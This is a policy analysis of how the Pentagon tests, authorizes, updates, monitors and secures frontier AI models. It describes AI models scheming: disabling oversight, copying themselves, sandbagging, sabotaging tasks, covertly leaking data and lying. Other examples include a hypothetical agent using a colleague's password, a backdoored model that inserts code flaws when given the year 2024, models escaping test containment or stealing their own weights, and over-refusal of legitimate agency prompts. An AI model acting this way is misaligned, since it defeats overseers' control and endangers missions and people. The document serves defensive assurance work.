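The Pentagon has experimented with open-ended testing. In January 2025, the CDAO announced the results of a red-teaming pilot in military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used three language models to summarize clinical notes and answer medical questions. They recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Clinicians can spot a dangerous omission that a general tester would miss, so this is a sound way to look for failures that nobody specified in one kind of work.

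The department has relied more on a contractor for benchmarking. In February 2024 it began a pilot with Scale AI, a data and software company, to develop tests for military uses of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the department still lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. The memo recommends government-led tests before each purchase and after fielding, a shared store of results, and red-teaming by military staff who know the classified threats. Scale AI also helps build AI systems for two US regional commands, which strengthens the case for government control of the tests.

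Benchmarks alone won't solve the problem of unspecified behavior, because a benchmark is another written requirement. This is true even of a benchmark for identifying ships in satellite images, although it is a better requirement than a commercial exam.

The dispute over vendors' own tests began soon after the CDAO awarded its four frontier AI contracts in July 2025. Khlaaf argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military systems. She said the models would probably not meet the usual military standards for critical work, judging by public test results. She warned that small errors in routine office tasks could build up and reach intelligence reports or military decisions.

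A defense official replied that the department would assess the models' risks and opportunities during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but declined to give details. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, called the answer a missed opportunity because it left out testing. He thought confidence should come from both the companies' internal results and the government's own tests. Anthropic pointed to its safety testing, its AI management certificate and its public leaderboard rankings, and said it does not share its model weights.

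The official had a reasonable point about timing, since a prototype contract is partly meant to let the buyer test the product. But the department offered no evidence that it had tested the models itself, and a management certificate doesn't show how a model will behave with military data.

### A background check for models

In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) of Apollo Research propose a way to fit the labs' alignment tests into military testing. Apollo studies *scheming*, in which a model pursues hidden aims that its developers or users didn't intend. The Pentagon's ethical principles already require AI to be reliable and governable. Governable means that users can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

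No test can prove that a model will always behave as intended, so Pistillo and Stix compare reliability testing to a background check, which looks for reasons not to trust someone. They list eight kinds of behavior to test for:

- disabling oversight
- copying itself elsewhere
- underperforming on purpose
- sabotaging a task
- secretly reporting information to outsiders
- gaming a performance measure
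- gaining access to restricted tools
- lying

A model that secretly reports its users for apparent wrongdoing is a bigger concern for the military than for most customers, because it might send classified data to a newspaper or to lab staff without clearance.

To check governability, testers also attack the controls around the model, assuming that the model is trying to escape them. Both kinds of test would start in developmental testing and continue in operational testing, first with unclassified data and few permissions, then gradually with more serious work. If the model showed any worrying behavior, it would go back to developmental testers.

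Before testing starts, agencies would write down the results they expect. For example, a program might require that the report-writing agent use someone else's password in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Showing this would take about 300 runs in which the agent never did so. The proposal would fit existing Pentagon procedures with few changes. Its weakness is the model's ability to recognize a test, which may be greatest in the artificial, low-stakes settings where testing would begin.

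### From the model to the mission

A model that passes all these tests may still fail once a program connects it to tools, other agents and tired operators. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing methods could keep such a promise.

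A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight assumptions that agents weaken. Testers assume they can set limits on what a system will do, what information it will receive and what it will connect to. They expect it to behave similarly on repeated runs, keep the same objective and remain the system they tested. They also assume that good components will produce a good system and that a person can supervise it.

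The report-writing agent could break most of these. It chooses which databases to consult, so testers can't list its inputs in advance. If it remembers past reports, it is no longer quite the agent they tested last month, even if nobody has updated it. Small errors also build up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without one.

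Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but that maturing methods could support narrower claims. A program might claim that the agent reports only on vehicles in one area, that software blocks its access to all but three databases, and that repeated runs on the same footage rarely give different results. Testers would judge the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its report. The evidence would have an expiry date, and a named owner would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

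The study reviewed methods and used invented scenarios. It did not test agents or assess how well operators can supervise them. Its argument still implies a limit on what defense programs can learn from a system card, because good results for a model are evidence about only one component of a system. However, a bad result, such as a habit of using other people's passwords, is a warning about every system built on that model.

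### Too few people to do it

The Pentagon would need staff to run such tests or check vendors' results. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has the job of building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring while speeding up adoption, but only 3 of its 10 positions were filled in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. The division doesn't have to test every system, because the military services and agencies do most of the work of applying the guidance, but three people can't give them much help.

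The department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a website's account of the GAO report. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's role and meeting schedule and address its staffing needs, and the department agreed.

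An earlier GAO report found that defense officials were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, including those about testing requirements, because department policy did not require them to. One program could therefore discover that an agent uses passwords that weren't issued to it while another program, unaware of this, was buying the same model.

With so few people, the Pentagon will have to rely on the labs for most general tests of dangerous capabilities and focus its own testing on how models behave in particular missions. But the labs' published results may not describe the model the Pentagon receives. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work, and a lab that removes refusals or screening for a military customer is delivering a different system from the one it tested. The contract should require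 the lab to repeat its capability and alignment tests on the version it delivers, with the military's settings, and to hand over the results before anyone connects that version to an operational system.

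## Approval to operate, model updates and monitoring in use

Before a model can run on a military network, its sponsor needs an authority to operate (ATO) from an authorizing official, a senior officer or civilian who answers for the risk. Chatbots need an ATO too, although Manual 5000.101 excludes them from its rules for AI testing.

### From classification to signature

Since 2014, the Pentagon has followed the Risk Management Framework, which is based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An office might, for example, want to use a commercial chatbot on an unclassified network, where staff would paste in personnel records and draft budgets.

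The office first classifies the system by how much harm would result if someone leaked or altered its information, or if the service went down. Leaked personnel records could do serious harm, while a day without the chatbot would do little. Cloud services also get an impact level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 covers data classified up to Secret.

These ratings determine which security controls the system needs. NIST's catalog has more than 1,000, and a typical system uses a few hundred. The chatbot would need two-factor login, encryption, a log of who used it and when, and separation between the military's data and other customers' data.

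Assessors then test the controls by reading configuration files, scanning for known flaws and trying to break in. They list each weakness with an owner and a date for fixing it. The authorizing official weighs the weaknesses against the need for the chatbot, then approves it, approves it with conditions or refuses. An approval usually lasts up to three years. During that time the office repeats the scans, installs patches and reports any change that could affect security.

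The signature on an approval to operate resembles the one that accepts a hazard's risk under MIL-STD-882E. However, the approving official's list of dangers covers theft, tampering and loss of service, but not wrong answers.

### What ChatGPT's approval covered

On June 16, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported OpenAI's planned launch date in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. According to Tucker, ChatGPT arrived on August 31, about eight weeks late, with approval for unclassified work.

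An approval of this kind gives users reason to trust the network, accounts, storage and software around the model, but little reason to trust the model's answers. Even if every security control works, the model could invent a regulation when an officer asks about overseas housing allowances.

The report-writing agent that logs in with a colleague's password is a harder case. The controls address stolen passwords, but this password is valid and the agent is using it from a permitted machine, so the log will show an ordinary login unless the database also requires a second factor. In 2025 NIST began drafting extra controls for AI systems, including agents. These should help against tampering and leaks, but a secure model can still give wrong answers about housing allowances.

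Restricting what a model can reach limits the damage it can do. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who had no API access to GenAI.mil, could not build agents and could not use the tool inside an inbox. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude account, what took four hours on government systems. The restrictions slow work, but a chatbot that can only answer questions can't delete a database. If the department gives the same model access to tools, the approval for the chatbot shouldn't carry over to the agent.

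### Faster approvals

Reciprocity is one of several ways the Pentagon has tried to shorten the approval process. Under reciprocity, an official relies on another office's security evidence instead of ordering the same tests again. The deputy secretary of defense made this the default in 2024. It works well for encryption, which doesn't depend on who is using the chatbot. But an office that drafts memos and an office that summarizes intelligence need different things from the chatbot, so one office's evidence is a poor guide to whether it is good enough for the other. The intelligence office could reuse the memo office's penetration test but would still have to run its own test of the summaries.

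Another is continuous authorization, which the department set out in a 2022 memo. The official approves a team's way of producing software, and the team can then release new versions without a new signature for each. To qualify, the team must monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively against attacks and build its software in an approved, secure pipeline. The method suits a product that changes every week. For a language model, the pipeline would also need tests of behavior. Without them, it would pass a new version that had no known software flaws but was much worse at its job.

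In September 2025 the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, intended to replace the older framework's static checklists and manual work. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations, and it relies heavily on automation and continuous monitoring. It is still a cybersecurity procedure, so its decisions would have the same gap even if they were faster.

The Army's Project Gatekeeper automates security checks on code that companies submit. According to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026), an Army platform tests the code in an isolated enclave against the service's security standards and reports the result in close to real time. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to be able to log in, submit code and get a green check mark within minutes, a process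 that often takes months by hand.

Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026, for vendors who hold a Defense Department access card. The Army plans to open it to others, so that companies can find and fix problems before bidding for a contract. The Army also plans to add frontier models that would strengthen the security tools and help decide which flaws to fix first. An Army official said the aim was to make the process more accessible, not to lessen the requirements.

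This is a clear improvement for ordinary software. For the report-writing agent, Gatekeeper could examine the code that connects the model to the databases and might well find an unprotected password there, but that examination wouldn't show whether the model would use the password. Frontier labs could use the same method for their internal tools, where a quick, uniform security check would be useful before an agent gets access to a new server.

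### When the model changes

An approval describes a system as it was when the assessors tested it. NIST's guidance calls for another review after a significant change, such as a new operating system or a new network connection. If a lab replaces a model's weights, the servers, logins and connections may all stay the same. The replacement would then count as a small change under the usual security criteria, even though it can alter every answer the system gives.

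Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon also wants new models within 30 days of public release. ChatGPT took almost seven months to arrive after OpenAI's announcement on February 9, 2026. At that pace, if a new model came out every three months, each would be about two generations old when it arrived. If the department instead accepted new versions under the old approval, its test results would be for a model it no longer used.

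The severity of the conflict depends on how the lab delivers the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes in unusual detail how Claude models are updated on the Pentagon's systems. Each model is static, so Anthropic can't update it like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that mimic real work before it goes into operation, so the Pentagon can refuse an update. With an ordinary commercial service, a lab can change the filters, the standing instructions or even the model behind a product name, and the customer may notice only that the answers are different.

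The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a similar problem by letting the manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a plan that describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test each one. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An authorizing official could do the same by attaching a schedule like this one to the original approval.

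| Change | Tests to repeat | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that doesn't touch the model | Automated security scans | No new signature |
| New standing instructions, filters or answer settings | Mission test set and refusal rate | System owner |
| New weights, fine-tuning or compression | Mission test set, plus capability and alignment tests | Authorizing official and mission commander |
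| New tool, database or permission | The whole agent, including attempts to exceed its permissions | Authorizing official and mission commander |
| New use | All tests relevant to that use, and a new safety case | Authorizing official and the new mission's commander |

The mission commander's signature matters because the authorizing official is usually a network expert who can't judge whether a change in the summaries is tolerable.

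The contract would have to require the lab to announce every change listed in the table, with enough notice for testing. It should also require a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does. The department can then compare hashes to confirm that the model it is running is the one it tested. If the lab keeps the weights on its own servers, it would have to let someone the department trusts make the comparison.

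Testers need to set the pass mark before they see the results, and it can't depend on the average score alone. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 1,000 mission questions wrong. The new one corrects 45 of those errors but gets 25 other questions wrong, so its total falls to 40. The drop of 20 is about 2.4 times its standard error of √(45 + 25) ≈ 8.4, so the improvement is probably real. But analysts have learned where the old model fails, and nobody is watching for the 25 new errors. A good rule would require a person to read all 25 and would block the update if any of them could lead to a mistaken attack, whatever the average score.

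A program can repeat the 300 or so runs that check for borrowed passwords in one night. Most of the delay would come from people reading the results. Two weeks should be enough for a routine office tool if the lab hands over the model when it releases it to the public. An agent that helps choose targets would need longer, and the 30-day goal shouldn't apply to it.

Waiting to finish testing an update is sometimes riskier than installing it right away, as when a lab finds that a simple trick gets past a model's safeguards. In such cases, the schedule should let the department install the fix first and finish testing within a few days. The department should also keep the previous version ready in case the fix does more harm than the flaw.

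### What a lab can see

Tests before an update can't anticipate every use, so labs also monitor how their models are used. On commercial services they log usage, run classifiers to detect misuse, and suspend accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. It judged the group to be a Chinese state group and banned the accounts as it found them. A lab can respond this way only if it can see the requests and refuse them.

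Anthropic could neither monitor nor block uses of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Its commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a more limited monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could therefore say in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

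The arrangement makes sense because prompts on a classified network are themselves classified, and a commercial misuse classifier would interfere with legitimate work there. A question about how to destroy a bridge, for example, is ordinary for an army engineer. A similar problem arose in civilian government in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service to suit the agency's work.

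The department would therefore have to do the monitoring itself. An ATO already requires logs, but security staff search them for intruders, not for an authorized user who is misusing the model or a model that is misleading its user. The department would have to keep the prompts, the answers, every action an agent took and the model version, and have someone read the alerts. Suppose users send a million requests a day and 10 of them are serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real, so reviewers would need a second filter or a narrower definition of misuse.

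The department would do better to monitor its agents' behavior. An agent's permissions are written down, so software can check each action against them and stop the agent at the first action they don't allow. This doesn't require judging whether a question sounds dangerous, and it would catch the use of the borrowed password if the login system recorded which account each agent is supposed to use.

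### The Pentagon–Anthropic dispute

In early 2026, an open conflict arose over who may limit the use of a military model and who may change it. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

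Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued mainly that the law predates AI's ability to assemble scattered information about people. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Defense Secretary Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, held that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael also said that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation made him doubt that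 the software would keep working when troops needed it. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, a designation that keeps a company's products out of sensitive systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger and indispensable. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

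Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly alter a future model before delivery. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the administrative record contained no discussion of the department's ability to test each model, or of why such testing would fail to reveal hidden biases.

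The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25 under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the 2–1 majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that are never updated.

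Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

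The two rulings can both stand because the California case was decided under a narrower law, which requires an adversary who might sabotage a system. For now, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Michael said the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models by September 10.

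The majority was right that a department depends on whoever trains the next version of a model, because the trainer decides how it behaves and testing can miss a hidden change. In 2024, Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A department that tested such a model without giving the year as 2024 could have approved it.

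But the same is true of OpenAI, Google and every other lab, so removing one of them does not reduce the danger. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. Michael argued more convincingly that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. A second supplier protects a mission if the first refuses a request, goes bankrupt or ships a bad update, whether or not anyone trusts it.

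### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says that the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but that they run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The agreement addresses autonomous weapons mainly by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI said in March that it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

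According to press accounts from April, Google's agreement allows use of its models for any lawful government purpose. It states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

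Anthropic had the firmest written promise but no way of knowing whether the department kept it. OpenAI accepted looser wording but, if its description is right, kept some ability to see and block misuse. Google's reported terms are the weakest for a lab that wants to limit use, because the customer can interpret the wording and have the filters changed. OpenAI's arrangement is the most useful for assurance because its staff could notice malfunctions as well as misuse. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the rule the White House adopted in June.

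### Memorandum 11

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that service members depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

The rule is about capability, so a lab that could switch a model off would break it even if the lab never did so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums up the demand as no "kill switches". An ordinary commercial account that the provider can suspend would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether the government's approval could make such a power acceptable. In the memorandum, the words about approval come right after "materially modify" and may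 apply only to that. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies them to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, OpenAI could keep its filters if the department approved each use of them.

The memorandum doesn't define a material modification either. New weights surely count, but a lab might argue that a revised filter doesn't, even though it could make a model refuse half of an intelligence unit's questions. The schedule of changes proposed above would settle which changes count under each contract. The memorandum also leaves open whether a refusal that the lab trained into a model before delivery "prevents use". If it does, the rule would forbid the limits that labs place on help with biological weapons, and the department has no obvious reason to want those limits removed.

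As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, even those that work only as subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example to keep testing a company's model, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that AI systems undergo testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and that they are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Because the government has removed the labs' ability to shut systems off, it must be able to do so itself. The memorandum ordered several documents that could explain how.

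| Document | Due in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | Not specified |
| Classified annex | September 3 | None |
| Computing roadmap, including an AI test range | September 3 | Not specified |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | October 3 | After White House review |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | October 3 | After review, "where appropriate" |

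All these dates have passed, but it is unconfirmed which documents the agencies have finished. The last two were due to White House officials, so the agencies could have submitted them on time without publishing anything. The test methods matter most to the labs. Until the labs know what the department will test, they can't run the same tests before delivery, and each new version is likely to take longer to approve.

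The documents will also need to cover defects that a lab discovers after delivery. Anthropic did not establish until September how readily Mythos 5 ignored signs that its targets were real. If a model with that defect had been running on a military network, Anthropic could have withdrawn it from commercial customers the same day, but under Memorandum 11 it could only have warned the department. When engineers find a dangerous fault in an aircraft, the Air Force can order every affected aircraft grounded until mechanics have fixed it. For a model, the contract would require the lab to report a serious defect within a day or so, and would name an official with the authority to suspend that version on every network where it runs. The official would also need a tested replacement, because commanders will resist losing a tool during an operation if they have nothing to use in its place.

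## Protecting model weights, sites and staff

The Pentagon can suspend a faulty model on its own networks, but the lab keeps the original weights on its servers. A thief who copied them could run the model without its filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and search in private for inputs that deceive the military's version. Account bans and recall orders would not affect the copy.

### The layers of defense security

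A foreign intelligence service that wants the drone tool's weights may find it easiest to recruit someone who works on the tool, so defense security starts with clearances. An employer sponsors the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire about relatives abroad, debts, drug use and travel. Investigators check the answers, and an official decides whether to trust the applicant. RAND, a research organization, counts up to six steps in the process. The next full investigation used to come five or more years later, so new problems such as gambling debts could go unnoticed in the meantime. PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Personnel Security Programs* describes a federal law that now also requires agencies to run automated checks between full investigations.

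Compartments limit what an employee recruited by an intelligence service can take. A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give someone access to Sensitive Compartmented Information; they must also be approved for the particular compartment. If the program works this way, someone who labels drone footage can't access the model weights, and a service that bribed her would get only footage.

The service might instead try to listen from outside. Accredited secure rooms have continuous walls, soundproofing and no wireless devices, and some have shielding to block the faint radio signals that computers give off. Guards must arrive within 5 minutes of an alarm if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers.

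Remote hackers can't reach isolated networks from the public internet, but people can still carry malicious software in on physical devices. In 2008, malicious software got onto classified US military networks from a flash drive.

Two-person rules guard against misuse by people who already have access. The National Security Agency began requiring two people for sensitive administrator work after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a huge number of its documents in 2013.

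Insider-threat programs combine personnel records, computer logs and reports from colleagues to find warning signs that no single office would notice. They depend on people reporting what they see. Supervisors of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop, but some of them didn't report everything they knew. He kept his access and went on posting secrets online until his arrest in April 2023.

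### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a lab's model weights. They also defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
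| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The labs' documents mostly give targets on this scale or controls that a reader can compare with it. Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included more than 100 security controls, among them two-party approval for access to weights, a list of the only software allowed to run on company machines, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company aimed to stop sophisticated criminals, but not states that specifically target it or sophisticated insiders who have or can get access to the systems that process weights. This target is roughly level 3 without its hardest part, protection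 against such insiders.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The higher security level in Google's September 2026 revision is "2+". OpenAI's 2025 framework lists types of security controls but doesn't give a RAND level. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms and blocked internet connections by default.

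Labs can also use chips that decrypt the weights only inside protected memory, so a hacker who controls the surrounding server still can't read them. But on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to stop physical attacks on the chip.

None of this is an outside audit, and a lab may miss its own target. Current best practice at the labs does not reach level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the same NIST security catalogs that defense systems use, or an equivalent, for ordinary protection of unreleased weights. If a lab used the same catalog, a military assessor could at least read its security plan without first converting it to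 a different set of controls.

### A draft standard for level 5

Nevo has since called for a national effort to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working on the design. In May 2025 its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), wrote in *Security* that the group had about 40 people and wanted to give US labs the option of level 5 within three years. The technical group has since grown to about 100 people. The target is now 2028 or 2029, when a lab should be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

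The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into chips before the manufacturer fixes the design. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse the whole draft.

Much of the design comes from the military. All work on the most sensitive models happens on a network with no outside connection, in rooms built to the government's standard for secret intelligence. "Weight enclaves" inside that network hold the weights. Each enclave stays in one building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave.

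The limit works because weights are large and text is small. Suppose a model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, copying would take

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days, even if the thief had the whole line. Yet the same line can carry about 30,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second, enough for 600 researchers or AI agents each reading 50 tokens a second. The cap doesn't depend on anyone detecting the theft, which makes it one of the most useful ideas in the draft for military systems as well. It protects a small model much less. If the drone tool's weights fill 1 gigabyte, they could leave through the same line in a little over two hours.

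Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of outside training data, which may contain hidden attacks that no available filter reliably catches if the attacker is skilled. They also ask how much assurance a company gets when its own security chief accredits its secure rooms. This provides less assurance than government accreditation, for the same reason that a lab's review of its own safety case provides less than an outsider's.

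A model that tries to steal its own weights is also an insider, but the March draft leaves protections specific to that threat for later versions. Those protections have become more urgent since OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment in July. The leader of the SL5 team is also building mock level 5 data centers in coordination with the labs, according to MATS, a research training program. OpenAI has its strongest models attack their own containment, and doing the same in the mock data centers would be a good test of them.

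### Two-person rules and insider-threat programs

Two-person rules need little adaptation, and Anthropic already has one. Suppose 200 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of deciding to steal them. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. If copying takes two people, the chance that the company employs two willing thieves in the same year is a little under 2 percent. Cutting the list to 20 people as well lowers it to about 0.02 percent. The calculation treats the thieves as independent, which is optimistic, because a spy service that recruits one employee may recruit a second. A tired colleague may also approve a request without reading it.

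AI agents create a problem the military rule never had to cover. If one copy of a model requests access and another approves it, both may have the same flaw, so a person should give the second approval. The SL5 draft requires at least one of the two parties to belong to the small group of staff with the highest level of vetting.

Labs can run insider-threat programs too, and they have good reason to. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Badge records alone would have suggested that he was at the office, but comparing them with travel and login records could have revealed that he was away.

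One part of the military program needs to change for labs. NIST's guidance treats disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers as possible warning signs. At a lab, that description could fit a safety researcher who argues against a release. Labs should keep staff complaints about safety away from the people who investigate theft, or employees may stop raising concerns.

### Clearances and an international workforce

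A lab can't copy the clearance system so easily. It has no authority to search government records, and the government normally grants clearances only to citizens with a sponsor. As of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Some of them are now citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude many of the labs' best people.

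The government came close to imposing something like it on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on June 30.

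In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it is about. Federal law also bars discrimination based on national origin in most jobs. Its national security exception covers government security programs but not a lab's private scheme.

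The SL5 draft offers a private substitute for government screening, with five tiers. Everyone completes a questionnaire modeled on the government's, and the top two tiers add interviews with the applicant and references. Checks recur every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. A June 2026 update in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* adds a second path, in which the government investigates applicants and makes the decision. The task force considers that path stronger but says it may need new legal authority.

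Just Security recommends adapting the technology control plans that aerospace and chip companies have used for decades. Most employees would need only basic screening. People who test unreleased models would face questions about their contacts with certain governments, and the few who can move model weights would face checks close to those for a security clearance. This is the most practical of the proposals because it considers a person's contacts and conduct before nationality and puts the burden on a few dozen jobs. Even with these plans, Chinese nationals may still need an export license for some work, and labs may have to keep them out of certain weapons-related tests.

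### What isolation would cost

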